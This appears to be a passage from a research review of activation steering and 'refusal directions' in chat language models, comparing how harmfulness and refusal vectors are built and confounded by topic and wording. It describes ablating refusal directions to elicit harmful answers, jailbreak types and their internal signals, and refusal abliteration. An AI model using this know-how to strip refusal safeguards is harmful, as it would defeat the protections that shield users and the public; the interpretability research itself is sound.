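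The authors confirmed that they measured the refusal rate in the inversion task as the share of "No" answers, because the prompt told the model to choose between two words. They called "refusal direction" mainly a functional name, since steering with the direction makes the model produce refusal words, which vary with the context. They wrote that this may be shallower than truly declining, and that it would be worth finding out whether models represent declining at all or have only learned to write refusal words. Without the instruction to choose a word, they expected the steered model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes reply with something like "No".

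That exchange limits what we can infer from the vector's name. It also suggests that Arditi and colleagues' selection method could favour a direction that mainly promotes refusal words over one that represents a decision to decline, because their quick measure of refusal uses the first token of an answer. They confirmed on complete answers that the chosen direction changes whether models refuse, but it may do so by changing the first few words, which then influence the rest of the answer.

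Other findings suggest that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different concepts. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak for some jailbreak prompts while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests changed the harmfulness signal little. The harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did, so a harmfulness vector probably depends more on which topics the harmful prompts cover than a refusal vector does.

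### Holding harmfulness fixed

A researcher can change the prompts instead of relying on the token position. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) use harmful prompts on both sides of the contrast. The unmodified model refuses the positive prompts and answers the negative ones. They subtract the average negative activation from the average positive activation at the last token of the template, which gives the bracket $\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}$ from the equation above. They say this contrast helps isolate refusal while reducing features of harmful content.

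Kwon and colleagues wanted models to refuse harmful requests and then suggest something safe, so they combined this refusal vector with a second one for constructive explanations. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the second vector's strength fixed at 1.0, increasing the refusal vector's strength from 0.5 to 2.0 raised the average refusal rate on four sets of harmful prompts from 78.1% to 85.4%.

They also use the refusal vector to decide when to steer. For each prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal vector at every layer, and they steer only if the average is above zero. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, 95.9% of the prompts that met this condition were harmful, and 76.5% of harmful prompts met it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 98.9% and 80.6%.

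These models refuse most harmful prompts, so a vector that detects harmful prompts well could encode harmfulness, refusal or both. A sharper test would compare the gate's scores on harmful prompts that the model accepts with its scores on harmless prompts that the model refuses. The refused harmless prompts should score higher if the vector encodes refusal, and lower if it encodes harmfulness.

Kwon and colleagues compared their gate with Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request. On Qwen2, Latent Guard had correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content. But in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, Latent Guard missed many adversarial harmful prompts, and their gate separated harmful prompts from mathematics questions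 more consistently.

For this comparison, Kwon and colleagues report building both signals with MaliciousInstruct as the harmful examples and Alpaca as the harmless ones. The advantage of their gate may therefore come from the token position or from averaging over layers, rather than from measuring refusal instead of harmfulness. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether using harmful prompts on both sides helps.

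### Why accepted harmful prompts may be different

Prompts that are all labeled harmful can still differ in how harmful they are. A model that accepts some of them probably accepts the milder or more ambiguous ones, or those whose wording makes them look innocent. Sorting the prompts by the model's response therefore brings back some of the difference in harmfulness that the researcher wanted to remove.

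For instance, suppose that the harmful prompts in a dataset are spread evenly from 4 to 10 on a scale of harmfulness, that the harmless prompts all score 0, and that the model refuses everything above 5. The harmful prompts average 7, so contrasting them with the harmless ones gives a harmfulness gap of 7. Among the harmful prompts, the refused ones average 7.5 and the accepted ones 4.5. Contrasting these two groups instead reduces the gap to 3, which still leaves a good deal of harmfulness in the vector.

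The same reasoning applies to anything else that influences the model's decision. If alarming words make the model more likely to refuse, the refused prompts will contain more of them. If polite or technical phrasing makes it comply, that phrasing will be more common among the accepted prompts. Collecting more prompts won't remove these differences, because they are why the model refused some prompts and accepted others.

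Accepted harmful prompts can also be scarce. In the evaluations by Kwon and colleagues, unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refused 99.2% of AdvBench, so it accepted fewer than one prompt in a hundred. Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.5% of AdvBench but only 74.9% of BeaverTails, a large set of prompts covering many kinds of harm. Researchers who need enough accepted prompts will have to draw on sets with lower refusal rates, like BeaverTails, whose requests may differ more from one another.

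The four groups of Zhao and colleagues have the same weakness, because they also depend on which prompts the model accepted. Accepted harmful prompts might resemble harmless ones at the template token because they are mild. If that were the only reason, they should also resemble harmless prompts at the end of the request, but there they are closer to other harmful prompts.

Researchers who contrast refused with accepted harmful prompts could therefore measure both groups along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request. If the refused prompts score higher, the two groups still differ in harmfulness, and the researchers could choose a subset in which the scores match. This check depends on the quality of the harmfulness direction, which may itself be confounded.

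Some researchers sort prompts by whether the model refuses them, without holding harmfulness constant. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes a refusal direction by contrasting refused with non-refused prompts from BeaverTails. This guarantees that the two sides differ in refusal, unlike a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. However, the two sides can differ more in harmfulness than they do in *ALTSTEER*, because the prompts that the model answers may include harmless ones.

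Four works thus give similar names to vectors that they build in different ways.

| Work | Positive side | Negative side | Where the researchers read the activations | Name of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | The template token that works best | Refusal direction |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Last token of the request | Harmfulness direction |
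| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Refused prompts | Non-refused prompts | Last token of the template (Qwen3-8B) or fifth from last (Llama-3.1-8B) | Refusal direction |
| Kwon and colleagues | Refused harmful prompts | Accepted harmful prompts | Last token of the template | Refusal vector |

Two contrasting prompts always differ in their text. If random sampling leads a model to refuse a request on one run and answer it on another, its activations before the response are the same in both runs, so their difference is zero. To vary refusal while keeping the request the same, a researcher must read the activations during the response.

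### The two directions in different layers and during the answer

Chua and colleagues measured how the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes across a model's layers, and then during its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction from the request and the refusal direction from the template peaks around layer 12 and falls in the late layers (about 20 to 28). Whether a model separates harmfulness from refusal therefore depends on the layer as well as the token.

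This matters for steering because researchers usually steer near the middle of the model. Kwon and colleagues steer the same model at layer 13, near where the two directions are most similar. A vector from that layer will tend to encode both properties, even if the researcher selected the prompts carefully. However, the high similarity at layer 12 could also come from the prompts. Chua and colleagues derived both directions from the same AdvBench and UltraChat prompts, so the directions share any differences in topic and style between those two collections.

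For the answer, Chua and colleagues average the activations over the first 32 tokens. They compare three kinds of answer: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers to the same requests, and ordinary answers to safe requests. To obtain the harmful answers, they ablate the refusal direction. Before rescaling each vector to length 1, they compute

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},$$

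where each $\bar h$ is the average activation for one kind of answer. The harmfulness direction compares two kinds of answer that both comply, so refusal is roughly equal on its two sides. The refusal direction comes from a completion contrast.

At layer 12, these two directions and the two from the prompt lie close to a single axis. By layer 27, the two harmfulness directions align with each other, as do the two refusal directions, but harmfulness is nearly perpendicular to refusal. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families.

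These results make it less likely that the low cosine similarity in Llama 2 came only from reading activations at different tokens. If it had, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer should not match, but they are aligned at layer 27. The match between the refusal directions is weaker evidence. Chua and colleagues ablated the prompt's refusal direction to produce the harmful answers, and if they also recorded the activations during ablation, subtracting those activations would create some of the match.

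The near-perpendicular result also depends on how the two directions are calculated. The average for harmful answers is added in the harmfulness direction and subtracted in the refusal direction, which by itself tends to make their cosine similarity negative. If the three averages were equally far apart, the similarity would be −0.5. If harmfulness and refusal are perpendicular features and nothing else differs, the two directions are perpendicular only when the model represents as much harmfulness while refusing as while giving a harmful answer. That is plausible because the harmful request is still in its context, but another kind of answer might give a different result.

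Chua and colleagues then looked at three types of successful jailbreak. With prompts that give the model a persona, the harmfulness signal was high and the refusal signal was low before the answer began. With reworded requests, the harmfulness signal was low and the refusal signal was high. Requests disguised as code had low values for both. The result for reworded requests doesn't fit the name "refusal direction" well, because the model complied even though its activation along that direction was high.

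During the answers, the signals along both directions rose for the persona and reworded prompts, and rose less for the code prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even when it had not recognised the request as harmful. But the rise may be partly due simply to the subject and vocabulary of the answers. Their harmfulness direction for answers came from comparing harmful text with ordinary text, so harmful text will score highly along it for those reasons alone.

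The rise along the refusal direction is more surprising because the model was not refusing. Chua and colleagues interpret it as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the answer. The rise could also mean that this direction tracks something that usually accompanies refusal, such as a representation that the model should object.

Evidence from multi-turn conversations is consistent with the late-layer results. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports weak cosine similarity between harmfulness directions from the request and directions that separate successful from failed attacks, and describes the two as partially distinct. The directions in Llama-3.1-8B also seem only partially distinct, because they align closely in the middle layers.

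Training can also change how closely a model links harmfulness and refusal. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to make harmful requests activate both directions and harmless requests activate neither. The cosine similarity between the two directions rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in later layers, and the average success rate of jailbreaks fell by more than three-quarters. The same harmful and harmless prompts can therefore produce a vector with a different mixture of harmfulness and refusal after further safety training.

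## How much of the vector is topic, or the kind of refusal in the prompts?

A steering vector built from harmful and harmless prompts will usually capture some information about topic, because the two sets cover different subjects. It may also reflect why the model refuses the harmful prompts. Besides refusing dangerous requests, chat models decline unclear requests and requests they can't fulfill, and they word those answers differently. Researchers have studied both components mainly by comparing vectors from different kinds of refusal and by writing prompts that hold the topic fixed.

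### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 refusal directions in each of three chat models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six come from prompts about safety or content policy, such as requests for hate speech, professional advice or help with crimes. Two come from requests beyond the model's abilities, including questions that treat it as a person with a body and a past. Two more come from requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) that contains unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them on the surface.

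Each direction is the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts that the model should decline and on 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the researchers read these activations at layer 20, at a template token just before the answer. The cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, and −0.06 between those for incomplete requests and XSTest. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy (including XSTest) and one for the model's limits and unclear requests. Directions computed from different prompts of the same kind usually had a similarity above 0.95, so chance doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

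The middling cosine similarities are hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from the same collection, WildGuardMix. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt, and $c$ the average for the harmless ones. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between $a - c$ and $b - c$ is 60 degrees. The cosine similarity is then 0.5, even if the two kinds of refused prompt have nothing in common. A value near 0.5 is therefore not good evidence of a shared component, though a value of 0.92 is.

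The datasets also seem to have affected the directions. All four directions in the second cluster contrast prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should not simply fulfil, with harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. They therefore include any difference in writing style between the two datasets. Averaging the published similarities shows how closely the other directions match these four.

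| Direction | Source of refused prompts | Source of harmless prompts | Average cosine similarity with the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |
| Four content-policy directions | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| General safety | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

The CoCoNot and WildGuardMix safety directions both concern harmful requests, but the CoCoNot direction is much closer to the directions for unclear and impossible requests. A consistent difference between the datasets would produce this pattern, but so could milder or more ambiguous safety prompts in CoCoNot. Joad and colleagues point out that the directions don't cluster by dataset, since the CoCoNot safety direction groups with the other safety directions. However, a dataset can contribute to a vector without determining the vector's cluster.

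### Similar effects at high strength

To compare the directions' effects, Joad and colleagues steered each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model had refused half of each group. At a strength of 100, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen, but the one from incomplete requests raised refusal less in Llama and left it almost unchanged in Qwen. The researchers describe the directions as "a shared one-dimensional control knob".

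When a model refuses nearly everything, it is hard to see much difference between directions. An appendix to the same paper gives Gemma's results at lower steering strengths, where the two clusters separate.

| Strength | Refusal of harmful prompts, all directions | Over-refusal, limits and unclear requests | Over-refusal, safety and content policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–24% | 21–29% |
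| 30 | 91–99% | 38–40% | 56–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% | 96–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% | 98–100% |

At strength 60, the safety directions made Gemma refuse almost every harmless prompt, while the direction from incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half. The near-identical results at strength 100 are therefore partly due to saturation.

The additive picture of steering vectors explains how vectors with different mixtures of features can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses everything once its activation has gained 45 units along a refusal feature. Two directions of length 1 have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 with that feature. At strength 60, they add 54 and 30 units, so only the first makes the model refuse everything. At strength 100, they add 90 and 50 units, so both do, even though refusal makes up 81% of the first direction's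 squared length and only 25% of the second's.

The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal looks similar across kinds of refusal once strength is accounted for. At strength 60, the directions for limits and unclear requests produced about as much refusal and over-refusal as the safety directions did at strength 30. This fits a shared refusal component that some directions contain more of than others.

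At strength 10, over-refusal is well below the 50% at which the unsteered model should have started, which is odd because steering towards refusal shouldn't make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts. The original sorting of the prompts probably doesn't match the model's behaviour in the later run. In the corresponding results for Llama, the unsteered model refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, where the design called for 50% of each. Comparing the rows of the table with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with a 50% baseline.

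Ablation has less uniform effects than addition. When the researchers ablated a safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing safety prompts but still declined many unclear or impossible requests. The remaining refusals must depend partly on something the safety direction doesn't capture.

### The reason the model gives

The directions differed most in how the steered model explained its refusals. For each direction, Joad and colleagues took 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused without steering, and had a language model classify the reason given in each steered answer. The test therefore measures the wording of refusals, not their frequency.

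Gemma cited its own limits in every answer when steered with either of the two directions built from requests beyond the model's abilities. With the direction built from incomplete requests, it treated 76% of the prompts as unclear. With each of the seven directions in the safety cluster, it gave safety or ethical reasons most often, in 56 to 100% of answers. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, Gemma described itself as "not a person" under one direction and replied "I can't understand what you're saying" under another.

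The pattern was weaker in the other two models. When Llama was steered with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, safety was the most common reason for refusing, but it appeared in only 48% of answers. When Qwen was steered with the direction from incomplete requests, most answers were not refusals. So the kind of refusal in the prompts clearly affects the vector in Gemma, but it doesn't reliably determine the style of refusal in every model.

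When the steered model replies that it doesn't understand a perfectly clear question, the vector may simply be making it more likely to use the phrases that models use when a request is incomplete. Or the vector may contain the model's judgement that the request is incomplete, which then leads to those phrases. Asking the steered model whether the request was clear would help to distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity arises between harmfulness and refusal.

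A second experiment transferred the style of one kind of refusal to another. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, gave Gemma-2-9B questions about itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. The model normally deflects or refuses, often by describing what kind of system it is. They added a difference-of-means vector between harmful and ordinary prompts at layer 20 and counted safety words such as "harmful" and "illegal" in the answers.

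Without steering, the answers contained 2.55 matches per 100 tokens. Adding the vector at its natural length raised this to 7.11, and adding twice the vector raised it to 10.37. Random vectors of the same length gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The steered model still refused more than 80% of the time, and its answers stayed coherent. When asked for its safety guidelines, it said that it couldn't provide information that people might use to harm others, whereas without steering it had introduced itself as an AI assistant.

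Khindkar and Povarova got this large effect with a vector built from only ten harmful and ten ordinary prompts, and they tested it on only ten questions. But at the highest strength, all ten answers contained at least 3.8 matches per 100 tokens, so the average didn't come from a single unusual answer. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar rise, from 1.72 to 6.37, over a narrower range of strengths.

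The word list is a bigger concern, because it includes refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". Some of the rise comes from the model refusing in more formulaic language, which it could do without giving safety as the reason. The measure of refusal was also loose, since it counted deflections. In a separate test, a language model classified 65% of the unsteered answers as formal refusals and the other 35% as deflections. Steering may have turned some of the deflections into formal refusals as well as changing the reasons the model gave.

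The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. When Khindkar and Povarova added a vector from questions about the model to harmful prompts, phrases such as "language model" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They suggest that the harmful-minus-ordinary vector contains both the category of the prompt and the vocabulary of refusal, while the other vector contains mainly the category. If so, two vectors built the same way can differ in how much refusal wording they contain.

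### Two checks on topic

The prompts for different kinds of refusal may also differ in topic. If unclear requests were mostly about household matters and safety prompts mostly about weapons, the 11 directions could differ only because of topic. Joad and colleagues ran two checks for this.

For the first, the researchers had a language model describe the subject of every refused prompt without telling it the kind of refusal, then merged the descriptions into 18 domains. The largest domain, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The researchers concluded that subject matter does not separate the kinds of refusal and that domain alone can't explain the differences between their directions.

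The audit rules out the simplest topic confound, in which each kind of refusal has its own topic. But two sets can cover the same domains in very different proportions. If politics made up 40% of one set and 5% of another, it would still contribute a large difference between their vectors. The domains are also broad enough that law could include both requests to forge a contract and requests to explain one.

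The audit also covered only the refused prompts, so it can't measure how much they differ in topic from the harmless ones. All ten directions that use WildGuardMix as their harmless side could contain a good deal of topic even if the refused prompts were perfectly balanced by topic.

For the second check, a language model rewrote the 32 refused prompts used to compute a direction so that each kept its topic but called for a different kind of refusal. The researchers recomputed the direction with the same harmless prompts, added it to Gemma at strength 100, and classified the reasons Gemma gave for refusing 50 harmful prompts.

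| Original prompts | Rewritten as | Reason counted | Unsteered model | Steered with the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Beyond the model's abilities | The model's limits | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety | Unclear | The request is unclear | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety | Unsupported format, such as audio | The model's limits | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Unclear | Safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
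| Beyond the model's abilities | Safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Unsupported format, such as audio | Safety | Safety | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Four of the six rewrites moved the reasons towards the intended kind, but only the rise from 6 to 26 is large. The other three differences, of four to seven answers out of 50, could easily be chance, although all go in the expected direction. The researchers suggest that the remaining two rewrites failed because a model that recognises a request as harmful will refuse it on safety grounds, however it is rewritten.

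The comparison with the unsteered model leaves out steering with the original direction. In the earlier test, both directions from requests beyond Gemma's abilities led the model to cite its limits every time, so it never gave safety reasons. After the rewrite to safety, the new direction produced safety reasons in 31 of 50 answers. The effect of rewriting may well be larger than the change from 26 to 31, although the two tests used different prompts and categories.

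If the original directions had contained only topic, rewriting the prompts within the same topics should have changed little, so the experiment is good evidence that the directions also contain the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions "primarily track" the reason for refusing, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the harmless prompts stayed the same. Any topic gap between them and the refused prompts was present both before and after rewriting, so the part of the directions that comes from that gap can't show up as a change in the model's reasons for refusing.

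### Signs of topic inside the vector

A sparse autoencoder shows a vector's components more directly. Khindkar and Povarova ranked the features in Gemma's layer 20 by the difference between their average activations on harmful and ordinary prompts. Of the top 15 features, three concerned harm, four concerned subject areas such as biology procedures, programming and security credentials, four concerned the type of text, and one concerned the model itself. The other three fitted none of these groups.

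These counts give only a rough idea of the mixture, because they don't measure how much each feature contributed and an automatic tool generated the feature descriptions. The harm and topic categories also overlap, since one of the features classed as harmful was about illegal drug transactions, which is a topic too. Still, at least as many of this vector's leading features concern the subject of the prompts as concern harm, so it would be hard to call the vector pure refusal.

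The mixture changed with depth. At layer 9, the leading features concerned things like step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions. By layer 31, they included apologies and safety warnings. A vector from an early layer is therefore likely to contain more of the prompts' subject and format, and one from a late layer more of the language of refusal.

Joad and colleagues also found features specific to particular kinds of refusal, and many of these look like topics. In the sets of requests beyond the model's abilities, there were features for drawing landscapes and portraits, transcribing audio, and picking stocks by a certain date. Requests for a drawing naturally activate features about drawing, so a vector for "things the model can't do" will partly represent what people happened to ask for in the dataset.

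Other features were common to all the kinds of refusal. The researchers listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished refused from harmless prompts in each of the 11 sets, and at layer 20 the lists had 893 in common. They see these as a shared core of refusal. The count probably overstates the size of that core, because only about 90 features are active at once in this autoencoder, so a list of 1,000 will include many that hardly distinguish the two sides. Steering with an average of ten features from a single set also raised refusal and over-refusal together in Gemma, which is better evidence of a common component.

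Another comparison by Joad and colleagues suggests that much of the usual vector is specific to harmful prompts. They computed one direction by subtracting activations on harmless prompts that Gemma answered from activations on harmful prompts that it refused. For a second direction, they replaced the harmful prompts with harmless ones that Gemma refused. The two directions should have been similar if both mostly represented refusal, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.12.

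The low similarity seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that activations at the last template token group by whether the model will refuse. But they studied other models, and Gemma may work differently. The harmless prompts that Gemma refused may also have produced a different kind of refusal. The classifier sometimes labelled a request for more information as a refusal, so many of these prompts could have been unclear. The low similarity would then be another case of different kinds of refusal having different directions. The similarity was higher, at 0.39, in a smaller comparison based on XSTest, where the harmless prompts sound alarming.

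### Matching the topic

Matching the prompts by subject can reduce the topic component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for two kinds of refusal, using 213 sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, another asks for something unsafe, and each of these two has a close variant that the model can answer.

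In one set, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number. The number belongs to a character in an invented novel, a named person in the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, or the building's management office. Subtracting the Library of Congress prompt from the novel character prompt gives a difference for refusals due to missing knowledge. The difference for safety refusals comes from subtracting the management office prompt from the one about the named person. Son and colleagues averaged each difference over all the sets.

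Son and colleagues found that the two topic-matched directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The WildGuardMix safety direction had similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 with the directions for unclear and impossible requests. Both studies used Gemma-2-9B, where the matched directions reached 0.71. The higher similarity between matched directions suggests that topic and dataset account for part of the distance between the unmatched ones. The comparison is rough, because Son and colleagues report similarity at the layer where it was highest and studied a narrower type of unanswerable request.

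Matching can also add to the similarity by accident. In the phone number example, both refused prompts name an individual and both answerable ones name an organisation. The instructions for writing the answerable prompts recommended public institutions for both kinds of refusal, so this difference probably recurs in other sets. Part of the shared direction may represent the difference between private individuals and institutions, even though each set keeps to one topic.

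Other results suggest that the shared direction still partly represents refusal. In the final layer of the Llama model, it promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed words such as "yes" and "sure". Adding either matched direction also increased refusal of answerable prompts, with a strong effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a weaker one in Gemma. The parts that the two directions did not share influenced the explanation, with one leading to answers about missing knowledge and the other to answers about safety.

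The weaker effect in Gemma may be due more to steering strength than to matching. Son and colleagues used strengths of up to 20, while the unmatched directions from Joad and colleagues made Gemma refuse nearly all harmless prompts only at strengths of 60 or more.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that directions from unmatched prompts controlled refusal in one 2B model, but directions from topic-matched prompts did not.

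One possible explanation is that the topic contributed to the vector's effect. A model that often refuses requests about hacking may link the subject itself to refusal, so a vector that includes hacking could affect refusal partly through that link. Removing the topic would then make the vector purer but less effective.

The matched prompts may instead have left too weak a signal. Petrov prefers this explanation, having found that the matched difference was about ten times smaller than the unmatched one. Petrov argues that the topic component is inert but makes the whole vector large enough to work. The additive formula doesn't support the claim that this added size helps, because a larger topic gap lengthens the vector without increasing the amount of refusal in it.

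More likely, matching also reduced the refusal gap. A harmless question about network security may make a model slightly cautious, so subtracting the activations for that question would remove some of the refusal signal along with the topic. Random variation between prompts would also make up a larger share of the smaller difference.

Son and colleagues show that a matched contrast can work. They rescaled their directions to length 1, so a small difference between the two sides did not by itself make the steering weak. They also kept only sets in which all six models refused both refusable prompts and answered both variants, which guarantees a difference in behaviour however similar the wording. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one added directions and the other tried to remove refusal, and Petrov tested a single small model with an unusual attention design. The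 XSTest direction is an intermediate case, since its harmless prompts resemble the unsafe ones without matching them one by one. At strength 30 it raised Gemma's over-refusal to 65%, within the range of the other safety directions.

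## What changes when the pairs are refusing and complying completions?

A completion contrast keeps the request the same and changes only the answer, which holds the topic fixed. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) pair the request "Explain dark matter" with the openings "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". The researcher then takes the difference of mean activations at some point in the answers. The two texts have identical activations up to the last token of the request, so anything the model has computed by then, including the request's topic and harmfulness, is equally available to both answers and should cancel.

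The answers bring back some of the request's content. A complying answer about dark matter contains a lot of physics, while a refusal may name the subject only once. Over many requests the individual subjects average out, but the complying answers still contain more detailed information than the refusals. If the requests are harmful, the complying answers also contain harmful text, so the vector will point partly away from harmful content. Harmless requests avoid this problem, but the model would rarely refuse them by itself.

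### Properties that differ between the answers

Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, apologise, and end sooner than helpful answers. These differences don't cancel when the activations are subtracted, and how much they affect the vector depends on where the researcher reads the activations.

Averaging over the whole answer makes the vector sensitive to length. Suppose a refusal feature has a value of 4 on the first ten tokens of every refusal and 0 on the rest. Its average is 2 for a 20-token refusal but only 0.4 for a 100-token refusal that goes on to suggest other resources, even though the model declined equally firmly in both. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all the tokens of longer texts could introduce length-related biases, and suggest the last token as an alternative. The last token has a drawback too, because refusals do not always end with the model declining. In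 one refusal that Wang and colleagues print, the model declines to compare nuclear fission with fusion and ends by saying it would be happy to help with something else.

Researchers can partly control the style of refusal. Kwon and colleagues use one system prompt to request a one-sentence refusal followed by a reason and a safe alternative, and another to request only a one-sentence refusal. Someone building a refusal vector could include both styles and make some of the complying answers as brief as the short refusals. Length and explanation would then vary on both sides and mostly average out.

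The instruction used to elicit the answers is another possible confound. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model answer each prompt under an aligned system prompt and under a malicious one, then averages the activations over each response. If such instructions are still in the context when the researcher reads the activations, the vector can include the model's representation of having received them. Wang and colleagues instead attach each finished answer to the request without the instruction. This removes the instruction but not its influence on the answer's wording. A model that refuses a physics question only because it was told to has no real reason to give, so its refusals may sound unlike those it gives to dangerous requests.

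Hiramatsu and colleagues try to cancel differences in wording after the answers are written. For each token of the positive answers, they find the negative token with the most similar activation in the same batch and subtract that activation. An activation contains information about both the token and its context, so subtracting a similar token's activation should leave mainly the context. One-to-one re-pairing would leave the average difference unchanged, but here one negative activation can be subtracted several times and others not at all, which changes the negative average. The method should work well for words that both sides use, such as "the" or "is". It can do little about "sorry" if no complying answer contains anything like it. It could also weaken the intended concept, since the most similar negative token may be one where the model was already being cautious.

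### Refusing by choosing a letter

Panickssery and colleagues avoid most of these wording problems by putting both answers in both texts. Their refusal pairs are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote about things a model shouldn't answer directly. One asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection. Option A suggests rewording sentences, and option B declines to support plagiarism. The refusal's opening phrase, tone and length are therefore the same in both texts. The vector comes from the final answer letter of 408 such questions.

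This design assumes that the activation at a letter represents the choice the letter stands for, and some evidence supports this. When the researchers let Llama 2 7B continue after a letter, it typically generated a justification for that option. The activations on the refusal questions also began to separate by refusing and complying at layer 10, with no such separation at layer 9. They also separated by "A" and "B", a bias that comes from the answer format.

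The vector had a clear effect on new questions in the same format and almost none on free-form answers. Subtracting it, leaving the model alone and adding it gave these results in Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the refusing option | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal in free-form answers, scored from 0 to 10 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

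The free-form questions were held-out multiple-choice questions without their options, so the topics can't explain the gap. The method can also work outside multiple choice, since the corrigibility vector raised the free-form corrigibility score from 2.82 to 4.70 at the same strength. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on refusing options, adding the refusal vector even lowered the free-form refusal score, from 5.34 to 4.42.

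Doubling the steering strength does change what the model writes. Asked for its favourite planet, the model said it had no personal preferences when the vector was added, and called itself a space enthusiast when the vector was subtracted. The vector also tracks refusal in text that the model has already written. In an answer declining to help hack an Instagram account, the activations on "I cannot help" aligned with the vector, while those on the words describing the hack pointed the other way. This is what one would expect if the harmfulness of the request had cancelled out within each pair.

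The pairs probably capture refusal, but in a form that mainly affects how the model chooses between written options. The model may use different representations to pick a refusal and to write one, or the same representation may need stronger steering before it changes the first words of an answer. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses the same refusal dataset for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, so any weakness in these pairs also affects its comparison of model sizes.

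### Using prompts to detect and completions to refuse

Lee and colleagues wanted models to refuse some kinds of request and answer the rest. Adding the same vector to every request can't do this, whichever contrast produced the vector, so they computed two vectors and used one to decide when to add the other.

The "behaviour vector" comes from 10,000 pairs of refusing and complying completions, made by combining 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 refusing and 100 complying openings. The activations are averaged over the tokens of each opening. Every instruction appears with every opening, so no instruction can be more common on one side. The variety of openings also keeps any single phrase from dominating, although the refusing openings still share whatever makes them sound like refusals.

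The "condition vector" comes from prompts. A language model wrote the positive prompts, which are 4,050 harmful requests covering 45 categories of harm. The negative prompts are randomly chosen Alpaca instructions. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. In both cases they took the first principal component of the centred activations instead of the difference of means.

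With $c$ for the condition vector and $v$ for the behaviour vector, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The function $f$ is a switch that equals 1 or 0 depending on which side of a threshold the similarity falls. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two sets of prompts. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the switch turns on at layer 7 when the similarity is below 0.048. The model checks the condition once, while processing the prompt, and then adds the behaviour vector throughout its answer.

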